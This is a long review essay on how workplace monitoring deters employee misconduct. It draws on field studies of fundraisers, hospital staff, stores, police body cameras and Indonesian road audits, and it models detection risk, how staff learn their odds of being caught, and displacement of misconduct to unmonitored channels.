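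In the 60 weeks before June 1994, the company cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 10%. That June it cut the share to 5% at twelve of its sixteen sites. At the other four it secretly raised the share to 25% but passed on only some of the results, so callers saw what they would have seen with 10%, 5%, 2% or no checking. It changed the apparent rate at three of these four sites halfway through the experiment. Neither callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

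The company treated a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied pledging or had only wanted information. On average, there were about 2 suspicious pledges for every 100 that donors confirmed. The table shows how many more suspicious pledges there were at each visible rate of checking than when the company checked 25%.

| Share of pledges that callers could see the company checking | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 confirmed, all 16 sites | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 confirmed, four experimental sites |
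|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Cheating rose most when the checks appeared to stop completely. At the experimental sites, it made little difference whether callers saw 10% checking or 2%. Nagin and colleagues suggest that people tend to overestimate small risks but recognise when the risk is zero. If so, a company could deter a lot of cheating with very few checks. However, only two sites ever had a visible rate of 2%, and only two had a rate of zero. The high figure for 5% across all sites is also doubtful, because the twelve ordinary sites switched to 5% in the same week, so the effect of anything else that changed that summer would look like an effect of checking.

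Callers could work out surprisingly fast that head office had stopped checking. With 10% checking, someone who invented four pledges a week would still have about a one in four chance of a week with no bad pledges on record, so one clean week wouldn't seem strange. But the probability of three such callers all having clean records would be about 1.6%, so if they compared notes, they could reasonably guess that the checks had stopped.

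Not all callers took advantage of the change. The researchers surveyed 156 callers at the four experimental sites just before it. Among the 39 at the site with no visible checks, the company found 81 suspicious pledges in the first week and 124 in the second, after callers had received their first blank report. Only 16 of the 39 made more suspicious pledges in the second week. Pledges that donors made and then regretted, which are mostly bad luck for the caller, fell from 40 to 27, whereas a general decline in the quality of calls would probably have increased these too.

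Each suspicious pledge that the company did not report to a caller in the first week was associated with about 1.3 more suspicious pledges from that caller in the second. This overstates the reaction, because a habitual cheat has many suspicious pledges in both weeks. Nagin and colleagues therefore made another estimate using only the differences in visible checking that the company had created. In that estimate, which covered the whole experiment, each unreported suspicious pledge led to about 0.7 to 0.8 more the following week.

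Callers with a better opinion of the company made fewer suspicious pledges. The researchers measured opinion by combining answers on whether the company cared about its callers, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Callers who thought better of the company also reacted less to getting away with a suspicious pledge. Each unreported pledge was associated with 0.9 more suspicious pledges the next week among callers with an above-median opinion, compared with 1.6 more among the rest. These are correlations, because callers' opinions weren't randomly assigned. Generally honest people may also tend to think well of their employers.

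Callers who thought they would struggle to find an equivalent job reacted more strongly than the others, with 1.3 further suspicious pledges for each unreported one, compared with 0.7. The standard theory predicts the opposite, because callers who value the job more should be more afraid of losing it. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these callers expected to struggle because they knew they had trouble controlling their impulses. Alternatively, fear of dismissal may have been restraining these callers more than the others, so their cheating increased more once the risk seemed to vanish.

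The main weakness is that the company varied checking between sites without randomly assigning callers to them. The callers also had high turnover and earned about what they could elsewhere, which limits how far the results apply to people with careers to protect. Finally, the company removed a check that callers already knew from experience, whereas a company that introduces a new check first has to make staff believe in it, so cheating might fall more slowly than it rose here.

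### A warning after getting caught

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested whether telling employees they had been caught would stop them from reoffending. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff for opening the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to look up. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them that night and sent nothing to the other 225. By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). The hospital delayed all discipline until the trial was over.

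It isn't clear how the hospital decided whom to warn. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised in the title, but they write in the methods section that the hospital selected employees at random. They don't explain how. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes it as randomised. The article has other signs of carelessness, such as a description of a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. Still, the two groups would have had to be very different from the start for selection alone to produce 2% in one and 40% in the other.

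The registry entry also defines the main outcome as further violations within 12 weeks, whereas the article counts them until the end of July. This difference hardly affects the result, because only 56 of the 326 further violations by unwarned staff came more than 90 days after the first.

Culbertson was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sponsored the trial and sells hospitals tools for reducing risks of this kind. The company used the trial to promote its approach in a press release, *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022). The 95% is the relative reduction from 40% to 2% among people the hospital had already caught, so it doesn't mean that warnings would prevent 95% of all unauthorised access.

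Both groups worked under the same monitoring, so the trial can't show whether the existence of access logs deters anyone. All 444 employees had opened a record despite the logs, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues considered it and decided against it. Only the warned group received an email that named the patient, gave the date and announced an investigation by the privacy office, with questions to answer within five days. Anyone who had assumed that nobody read the logs would now know otherwise. The warning is closer to what Nagin, writing about criminal punishment, calls specific deterrence, and it appears to have worked far better than prison does.

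However, fear of punishment may not be the main reason warned employees stopped. Of the 326 further violations by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. The hospital required written authorisation to look up relatives, friends or co-workers, so many of these employees may have been following the care of someone they knew without thinking of it as a breach. In the press release, Protenus presents the emails as education, and Jiang refers to "internal mistakes". If employees stopped because they had learned the rule, that was not deterrence, even if patients' privacy benefited just as much.

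The trial may also have made the unwarned group behave worse. Someone who opens a relative's record, hears nothing and opens it again could be drawing the same conclusion as the fundraisers with blank reports. A fairer summary might be that staff keep committing violations when a monitoring system detects them and nobody responds.

### Security spending and co-workers

The effects of monitoring are harder to study when the monitoring doesn't change at a known time, as research on convenience stores shows. In *Do Internal Controls Mitigate Employee Theft in Chain Organizations?*, Chen and Sandino (2008) compared up to 294 American stores in 27 chains, using data from 2003 and 2004. They measured theft by the cash missing from the till as a share of sales. The average store was missing $3,730 a year, or 0.3% of sales. Some of this came from mistakes in recording sales, and a few stores ended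 the year with too much cash.

Chains that spent a larger share of their costs on security did not have less missing cash. Monitoring may still work, since chains with worse theft may spend more on preventing it, as Chen and Sandino acknowledge. Security spending also includes alarms and armoured-car collections, which mainly protect a store from outsiders.

Stores with more staff hours had less missing cash. An extra 10,000 hours a year, a little over half the average store's total, was associated with a 26% reduction. Convenience stores often have only one person on duty, and Chen and Sandino think less cash went missing in better-staffed stores because employees could see each other. The evidence is fairly weak. They used a one-sided significance test, which gave a p-value of 0.058, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.12. Stores busy enough to need two people at the counter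 probably also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

The clearest result for security spending involves staff turnover. Stores with higher turnover had more missing cash, but this link was about two-thirds weaker in chains that spent one standard deviation more than average on security. Employees who plan to leave soon have less to lose from dismissal, and colleagues who have just met are less likely to notice unusual behaviour. Formal monitoring could plausibly matter more in such stores because the other reasons to behave honestly are weaker.

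### Experiments since 2023

Recent field experiments on monitoring have mostly measured effort rather than misconduct, so they provide only indirect evidence on deterrence. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports an experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer in which closer monitoring raised the ratings new staff received from their managers but led more of these staff to quit. If honest people also dislike close monitoring, a monitored company could lose them as well as thieves, and the selection effect of monitoring would be smaller than the restaurant study suggests.

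Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly assigned some online workers to digital surveillance. It had no significant effect on average performance, but output fell when the employer started or stopped the surveillance without citing the workers' performance as the reason. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, tested removing checklists from a firm's stores. Removing them helped only in stores whose regional managers had expected it to, and the gains coincided with more trust and commitment among employees. Since the fundraisers who resented their employer reacted most to the loss of checks, monitoring that damages trust might undo some of its own deterrent effect. In some experiments, monitoring has increased cheating.

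*Preventing theft in the workplace*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned experiment that deals with theft directly. Researchers, including economists at the universities of Cologne and Fribourg, arranged for a German restaurant chain to inspect randomly chosen restaurants for waiters who take payment without recording the sale. The entry gives dates in May 2024 and lists the trial as in development. The chain would announce the inspections in advance, so the trial would test monitoring that staff know about more cleanly than the study of the American software, in which each manager decided what to tell staff.

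### Small thefts, frequent chances and quick feedback

The studies all deal with minor misconduct that staff had many chances to repeat. In the restaurants, two or three servers accounted for the $108 of theft flagged in an average week, or about $40 to $50 each.

| Study | Size | Frequency | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce and colleagues | About $40 to $50 per flagged server per week | The software flagged 13% of servers' working weeks | Weekly report to the manager |
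| Nagin and colleagues | Callers with one suspicious pledge in a week earned about $41 a month more than those with none | About 2 suspicious pledges per 100 confirmed | Weekly report and pay deduction |
| Jiang and colleagues | No direct financial gain | 40% of unwarned staff repeated the violation within seven months | Email the same night |
| Chen and Sandino | $3,730 of missing cash per store per year | Not measured | Not measured |

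The hospital, where feedback was fastest and most personal, had the largest reduction, at 95% compared with 22% in the restaurants. This is weak evidence that speed matters, because the two figures measure different things. The hospital figure covers repeat violations by people who had just received a warning, while the restaurant figure covers all flagged theft, including theft by servers whose managers had said nothing to them. None of these employers randomly varied how quickly staff heard back, so the effect of speed remains as uncertain here as it is in criminology.

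Employees who have frequent chances for misconduct can learn the actual risk of being caught. A fundraiser made dozens of pledges a week and could tell from one or two blank reports that the checks had probably stopped. The growing effect in the restaurants may reflect similar learning, as servers gradually discovered what their managers could now see. An employee considering a single act of misconduct has no such experience and has to rely on what the employer says, rumours, and what happened to other people.

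Larger thefts generally require a higher risk of detection to deter. For a risk-neutral person who keeps the proceeds even if caught, theft stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain divided by the loss from getting caught. If losing her job would cost a server $3,000, a weekly risk of 1.5% would be enough to offset the gain from stealing $45 a week, and a manager who reads the reports could easily create that risk. Someone who could steal information worth $1 million, and would lose $3 million if caught, would be deterred only by a perceived chance above one in three.

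## How recording becomes a believed risk of being caught

Whether a recorder can create a one-in-three risk depends mostly on what the company does with the recordings. For an employee to get caught, the recorder has to capture the act, a person or program has to review that part of the recording, the reviewer has to recognise the act as misconduct, and the company has to trace it to the right person. The actual certainty of getting caught is the product of these four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

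$$\text{certainty} = \text{recorded} \times \text{reviewed} \times \text{recognised} \times \text{traced}$$

Suppose a company records 95% of what staff do on its systems and reviews 2% of the recordings. Its reviewers recognise half of the violations they look at, and the company traces 90% of those to the right person. The chance of being caught for any one violation is then 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.9%.

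A product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them, so this company can't raise the risk per act above 2% without reviewing more. The table shows what happens if it perfects one step and leaves the others unchanged. The last column assumes that the 50 acts are independent, which makes the risk 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, where *p* is the risk per act.

| Change | Risk for one act | Risk over 50 acts |
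|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 35% |
| Record everything | 0.90% | 36% |
| Trace every recognised act | 0.95% | 38% |
| Recognise every reviewed act | 1.71% | 58% |
| Review everything | 42.75% | Nearly 100% |

A better recorder would achieve almost nothing here. Reviewing everything would raise the risk for a single act to about 43%.

### One large theft and fifty small ones

Someone who breaks the rules once a week at this company has about a 35% chance of getting caught within fifty weeks, while someone who steals once and stops has a chance of less than 1%. At that risk per theft, a waiter with $3,000 to lose faces an expected loss of about $26, which outweighs a gain of $10. An insider with $3 million to lose faces an expected loss of about $26,000, which is trivial next to a gain of $1 million. A low review rate can therefore deter habitual petty misconduct but does little to deter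 a single large theft. To raise the risk of being caught for the large theft above one in three, the company would have to review about 78% of its recordings.

The 35% is approximate because real acts are rarely independent. An employee who repeats a trick that reviewers don't understand may be safe every time. If reviewers always recognised half of all tricks and never the rest, the average risk over fifty acts would be 29%. Once the company catches someone, though, it can review her old recordings and find violations it missed.

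The 0.9% estimate also holds only if nothing prompts the company to look. If a stolen customer list turns up at a competitor, investigators will probably go through every relevant recording. If there is a 30% chance of the theft coming to light this way, the thief's overall risk is about 13% (30% of 43%, plus 70% of 0.9%), far below one in three but about 16 times the risk from random review. Stored recordings can therefore deter some theft even if hardly anyone watches them, as long as the theft leaves another trace. Copying a file often leaves no other trace, because the owner still has the original.

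### How people learn the odds

Staff know few of these numbers, so their decisions depend on how likely they think they are to be caught. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on perceived risk, Tyler (2024) notes that perceived and actual risk often differ greatly. Nagin (1998), quoted in *Arrested Development*, wrote that policy can't deter crime unless it can change perceptions.

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, studied how experience changes offenders' estimates of their chance of getting caught. They used data from Pathways to Desistance, which followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. In a Bayesian model, people combine their existing beliefs with new evidence, which matters less to those who have already seen a lot of evidence. They measured this evidence as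 an offender's arrests divided by the number of crimes the offender reported. Offenders who committed one crime and were arrested raised their estimate by 6.3%, compared with those who committed one and got away with it.

A simple version of this kind of model is

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{n\,p_0 + k}{n + m}$$

where *p*₀ is the old belief, *n* is the number of past acts that the old belief is worth as evidence, *m* is the number of new acts and *k* is how many of them ended in getting caught. For one new act, getting caught instead of getting away with it raises the new belief by 1/(*n* + 1). If the 6.3% means percentage points, *n* is about 15, so offenders gave their existing belief roughly fifteen times the weight of one new experience.

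Imagine an employee who starts out thinking she has a 20% chance of getting caught and gives that estimate the weight of 15 observations (*n* = 15). After ten violations that nobody notices, her estimate drops to 12%, and after fifty it drops to under 5%. Getting caught the first time would have left her estimate 6 percentage points higher than getting away with it, but getting caught after fifty successes would make a difference of only 1.5 points. Anwar and Loughran likewise found that experienced offenders respond less to an arrest. An employer who ignores small violations for a year and then starts enforcing the rules will have trouble convincing the most frequent violators that they are likely to be caught.

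Someone considering a first offence can judge the risk of being caught only from what she already believes. If she thinks the risk is 20% when it is really 0.9%, that mistake could deter her from a single large theft for years. But she might discover the mistake by testing the system with something minor, such as copying a harmless file to see whether anyone asks about it. The people who run the monitoring system already know the review rate, so they are unlikely to overestimate the risk in this way.

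Employees also hear gossip about people who were caught and dismissed, but often only the culprit knows about a violation that the company missed. If each violation has a 0.9% chance of being caught, staff might hear about one catch and nothing about the other 116 violations. Publicising cases could therefore raise the believed risk of being caught well above the actual risk. This is less likely to work on staff who tell each other what they got away with, as the fundraisers may have done.

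Employers would benefit if catching people for one kind of misconduct made other kinds look risky too. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a US Department of Justice bulletin, describe what offenders learn about risk from an arrest as specific to the type of crime. Anwar and Loughran, however, report that offenders arrested for an aggressive crime also came to see crimes such as theft as riskier, though perhaps by slightly less than they did aggressive crimes.

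### Thresholds and vague odds

A higher perceived risk of being caught may not deter people until it passes some threshold. According to the bulletin, offenders in the Pathways data who thought the risk was below 30% were no less likely to offend when their estimate rose. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell much faster. If staff behaved the same way, convincing them that the risk was 10% instead of 1% would not reduce misconduct.

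That seems too pessimistic for most workplaces. A risk-neutral calculation would give a threshold near 30% for people who stand to lose a little over three times what they could gain, and a well-paid employee contemplating a small theft has far more to lose than that. The offenders were also teenagers, 16 on average, and nearly all had committed felonies. A teenager who answers "20%" may just mean "unlikely". The fundraisers also seem to have responded to checks that covered only a small share of pledges. However, for a theft worth a third of what the thief could lose, both the threshold and the calculation imply that slightly raising a low perceived risk of being caught won't help.

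Deterrence also depends on how vague the risk is. Most people would rather bet on a known 50% chance of winning than on an unknown chance that could be anything from 0 to 100%. In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011) used the Pathways data and hypothetical choices by college students to test whether would-be offenders also dislike unknown odds. They found some evidence that vague odds deter more than precise ones with the same average when people think the risk is low, and less when they think it is high.

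The 30% threshold is one possible explanation for the effect at low risks. A person who is sure that the risk is 20% can ignore it, but someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 40% has to take seriously that it may be above 30%. For an employer, this suggests saying little about a review rate of 2% and announcing one of 100%.

The evidence for keeping the odds of being caught vague is weaker than the bulletin implies. The bulletin states that uncertainty "dramatically" increased deterrence and recommends that police randomise patrols, but neither analysis tested random patrols. In the Pathways data, uncertainty meant how much a person's risk estimates varied between crimes, which is only a rough proxy for not knowing the odds, and the effect appeared for crimes committed for money.

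### Police body cameras

Police departments have run the largest experiments on recording people at work. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, and compared them with 1,035 officers who had none. They measured outcomes over about seven months in each of the city's seven police districts.

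The cameras had no detectable effect. In a 2017 working paper, Yokum and colleagues give baseline rates of 807 uses of force and 280 complaints per 1,000 officers per year for officers without cameras. Officers with cameras reported about 74 more uses of force, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 95 fewer to 250 more. They also had 57 more complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial makes a large fall in force unlikely but is compatible with a fall of up to about 12%.

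Other trials give a slightly more favourable picture. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review of 30 studies, pooled the results:

| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Use of force | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
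| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Assaults on or resistance to officers | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and it may not reflect better policing. Members of the public who know that a recording exists, or who have watched it, may drop complaints, including some false ones.

### Does rare review explain the weak effects?

Washington officers who had cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, with an average length of a little over 11 minutes. On 98% of days in 2016, the department had at least one video for every call that these officers attended. If the cameras failed to create a credible risk of getting caught, the problem was probably in a step after recording.

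Too little review is an obvious possible explanation. At those rates, 1,189 officers would produce about 145,000 hours of video a year, and watching all of it would take roughly 80 people working full-time. Yokum and colleagues don't report how much footage the department reviewed, but the vast majority of American body-camera footage goes unwatched, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

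Rare review explains some outcomes better than others. An officer who swears at a driver can reasonably expect that nobody will watch the video. If he breaks someone's arm, an injury report or a complaint gives a supervisor a reason to watch it. The average review rate therefore understates the chance that footage of serious force will be reviewed, and serious force was the main behaviour people hoped cameras would change.

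One rival explanation is that officers forgot about their cameras. Gradual forgetting should have produced an early effect that faded, but Yokum and colleagues saw no difference between the groups in the first 90 days. Another is that officers without cameras also behaved better because colleagues were recording them. In Washington, about a third of calls involved officers from both groups. Lum and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the studies they reviewed probably had some such mixing, which tends to hide real effects. But reported force and complaints in Washington did not change in either group when the cameras arrived, so mixing probably isn't the main explanation there.

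Washington's officers may have had less room to improve. The department had spent years under federal oversight after an investigation in the late 1990s found a pattern of excessive force, and bystanders' phones and street cameras were already recording its officers. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when there are fewer other cameras, and still found no effect.

The measures are also poor. Officers report their own use of force, and those with cameras may report a larger share of it, which could hide a real fall. Much of the reported force is presumably lawful, so deterring only unlawful force might hardly change the total. An officer in a struggle also may not be thinking about consequences at all.

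A better test would leave the cameras in place and change only the review rate. Three trials have come close, using Truleo software that analyses transcripts of every video. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two of them, which NHPR places in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina. Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional encounters became more common in Richland County, nearly doubling according to an early summary that NHPR quotes. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults and threats fell 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months. The city paid $250,000 for a year of the service and then dropped it.

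The third trial, in two smaller Arizona departments, was less encouraging. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers whose videos the software reviewed were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. It also fell in some analyses of the two departments combined, though these results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes.

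These results support the idea that rare review is part of the problem, especially for rude language. Officers talk to the public all day, so rude language resembles the fifty small thefts, and software that works from transcripts can recognise an insult more easily than a punch. But Truleo produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona, and seems to have done so in the other trials, so officers could game the ratings. Officers earned points for using more than 25 words to explain something, and some told the researchers they were playing by the software's rules. In Richland County, deputies could also see and respond to their ratings, so some of the improvement may have come from feedback rather than fear of being caught.

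### Why deterrence fades

Monitoring can lose its effect as people learn the actual risk of being caught. Tyler describes a 1982 study of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their earlier level as drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught. The learning model predicts this pattern because publicity raises drivers' initial estimate of the risk, and each time they drive drunk without being caught, they lower it.

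Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied a slower decline in monitoring's effect among hospital staff whose employers electronically tracked their hand-washing. The research, published in full in 2017, covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Skipping a hand wash is usually careless, so the study is better evidence of how monitoring's effect fades than of how monitoring deters misconduct.

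Hand-washing compliance rose when individual monitoring began and then gradually declined, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018). After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still higher than before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that compliance would take about ten years to fall all the way back, and concluded that managers can't "monitor and forget".

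Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues report that hand-washing compliance then fell below its level before the monitoring started. If monitoring had worked only by adding a risk of getting caught, compliance should have returned to that level. Staff may have concluded that management no longer cared about hand-washing, or the monitoring may have weakened their own reasons for doing it. In either case, a temporary monitoring programme could leave an employer worse off than no monitoring.

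Monitoring can also lose its deterrent effect when managers stop penalizing the misconduct it detects. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment with government nurses in Udaipur, India, who were often absent from work. A charity recorded their attendance, and the local health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved sharply at first. But after a few months the administration was letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which absence carried no penalty, and about a year and a half after the scheme began, it had no effect. The charity was still detecting absences, but the nurses had evidently noticed that managers had removed the consequences.

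### Announcements, random checks and follow-up

Announcing monitoring can deter misconduct quickly, but it can't sustain deterrence among people who break rules often enough to learn their odds of being caught. A company that reviews 2% of recordings could withhold that figure and rely on staff to overestimate it. Claiming to review everything would be unwise, because one ignored violation could expose the claim as false, and staff might then doubt the company's true warnings.

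Unpredictable checks cost no more than predictable ones. If reviewers look only at Monday's recordings, an insider who knows this can act on Tuesday with almost no risk. Choosing recordings at random gives everyone the same 0.9% risk every day but does not increase that risk, so random selection alone offers little protection against a single large theft unless people greatly overestimate the risk.

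Targeted review can raise the risk of being caught much more than random review with the same number of reviewers. Suppose 2% of sessions involve files worth stealing. Reviewing all of those takes about as long as reviewing a random 2% of all sessions, and it raises the risk for someone who steals such a file from 0.9% to 43%. Nobody would review the other 98%, so the company would need to keep some random checks to stop people from treating those sessions as safe. A program could instead screen every recording, as Truleo does, although it might detect a smaller share of the violations than a person would. Even a program that detected only 20% of violations would give a risk of 17% per act, about twenty times the risk from human review of a random 2%.

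A message asking an employee why they opened a particular file, like the warnings in the hospital trial, shows staff that somebody reads the recordings, which a login banner can't do. A company could send similar questions about unusual but innocent activity, which would raise the perceived certainty of being caught without waiting for anyone to break a rule. It should also count how many confirmed violations its managers excuse, so that it would notice if penalties were fading as they did in Udaipur.

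## Displacement to unmonitored channels

A company that reviews every session on its main server gives dishonest staff a good reason to use another channel. Criminologists call it displacement when misconduct moves instead of stopping. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, from a manual for police analysts, lists five ways crime can move: to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. For staff, place and method usually both depend on the channel they use, so the two can be combined, leaving four kinds.

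Suppose an employee who has been copying customer records through a server learns that the company records activity on it. She could switch to an unrecorded system (channel), wait until the reviewers are on holiday (time), copy from a database that nobody watches closely (target), or inflate her expenses instead (form). She could also stop. She might even become more honest about expenses because she assumes that the company now checks those too. That would be a diffusion of benefits, a fall in misconduct beyond what the employer monitors. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting.

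### Why effort moves to what nobody measures

The standard economic account of displacement comes from a theory of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured results. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores. Teachers would probably spend more time on the basic skills tested, but they would take some of that time from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

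In a simplified version of the model, a person divides her effort between two activities, putting *t*₁ into one and *t*₂ into the other. The activities bring her returns of *R*₁ and *R*₂, and the cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total. She chooses the amounts that maximise

$$R_1(t_1) + R_2(t_2) - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Suppose an employee can steal from her employer in two ways, and the employer monitors only one. Monitoring lowers the expected return from that method, so she uses it less. If each extra hour of effort is harder than the last, spending less time on the monitored method also makes an hour spent on the other easier, so she uses the other more.

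When unmonitored theft has diminishing returns, the thief replaces only part of the effort she withdrew from monitored theft. If her total effort stayed the same, another hour would be as burdensome as before, and she would have no new reason to spend it on unmonitored theft. So in this version of the model, monitoring always reduces the total effort she puts into theft. The result assumes that a new route needs no setup and that a thief can always use more of what she steals. The second assumption fails for an insider who wants one copy of a customer list, because either route gives her everything she wants. If monitoring makes one route too risky, she will use the other for the whole theft or give up.

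The substitute doesn't have to be misconduct. In the American restaurants with theft-monitoring software, servers may have turned to selling more drinks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward measured work less strongly when competing work is hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. They also pointed out that an employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the one it wants. For example, an employer has more reason to limit personal business at work for a bureaucrat on a fixed salary than for a salesperson on commission. A security team could likewise remove a route it can't monitor, which would make monitoring the remaining routes more useful.

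### Displacement is not inevitable

The model might suggest that displacement always follows, but research on crime has found it in only a minority of cases. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with window locks or cameras. The evaluations contained more than 570 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

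| What could change | Number of checks | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common only when the checks for crime moving to another place are included, and those make up almost half the total. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. An insider who finds a new channel is mostly changing method, and only 49 checks covered changes of method.

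The amount of crime displaced matters more than how often displacement occurs. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented, and on average those projects prevented more crime than they displaced. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

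These counts are rough because Guerette and Bowers' reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show either with confidence. It also notes that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, which an evaluation could easily miss.

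Thwarted offenders have good reasons to give up. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has hired a guard. Learning a new method takes time, and an unfamiliar area is riskier to work in. Offenders also tend not to know exactly where a crackdown ends, so they may avoid nearby streets that the police aren't watching, which would explain some of the diffusion.

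Many of these reasons don't apply to a skilled insider. The centre says displacement is more likely when people have a strong motive, know the alternatives and have easy access to them. An engineer who works on a company's systems every day may know several ways to move a file and can use all of them from her desk. If she is stealing for money, any method that delivers the file will do. In the Ghandali case, a US trade-secret prosecution, prosecutors allege a switch to photographing screens. An employee who takes office supplies because nobody is looking is more like the casual shoplifter, so monitoring may well stop him altogether.

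Displacement by insiders is also harder to count. Burglars who move to the next neighbourhood leave new victims who still call the police, but a file's owner may never notice that an insider has copied it through a different channel. The finding that displacement is the exception is therefore reasonably good evidence about petty workplace theft, but weak evidence about skilled staff stealing information.

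### The cost of the alternative route

How much misconduct moves to an unmonitored channel depends partly on how that channel compares with the monitored one. Sometimes the alternative is clearly worse. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Village officials could steal by, for example, billing for rock that never reached the road. In some districts, they learned before construction that government auditors were certain to check their project. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

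To measure theft separately from the audits, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and surveyors to find out local prices and wages. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what officials said they had spent. He also built four short test roads to see how much material normally goes missing when nobody steals any. In villages that were not certain to be audited, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were.

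The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In a survey, about 30% of households had someone who worked on the project for pay. Making an audit certain raised that chance by 8 percentage points more for relatives of village officials than for other villagers, and by 14 points more for relatives of the project's head.

Officials who could no longer steal as much cash may have given jobs to their families instead. Alternatively, officials facing an audit may have hired people they trusted to build the road well. If trust were the reason, villagers with many social ties should also have got more of the jobs, but Olken found no significant sign of this. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled work. He still calls the evidence for nepotism "by no means definitive".

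If officials were giving relatives jobs as a substitute for theft, the jobs were worth less to them than the stolen money. An official keeps the money from an inflated invoice, while a nephew's wage goes to the nephew, who has to work for it. Hiring the nephew also costs the village less, since it would have had to pay someone to do that work anyway.

Other alternatives are hard to set up but easy to use afterwards. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied importers evading customs duty in the Philippines. The government had hired private firms to inspect goods before they left nine Asian countries, but it exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000. Smugglers split shipments or understated their value to get under the limit. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500.

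Another remaining exemption let licensed manufacturers in special export zones import materials without duty or inspection. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. It was expensive for an importer to set up in a zone, but each shipment after that was cheap and fairly safe.

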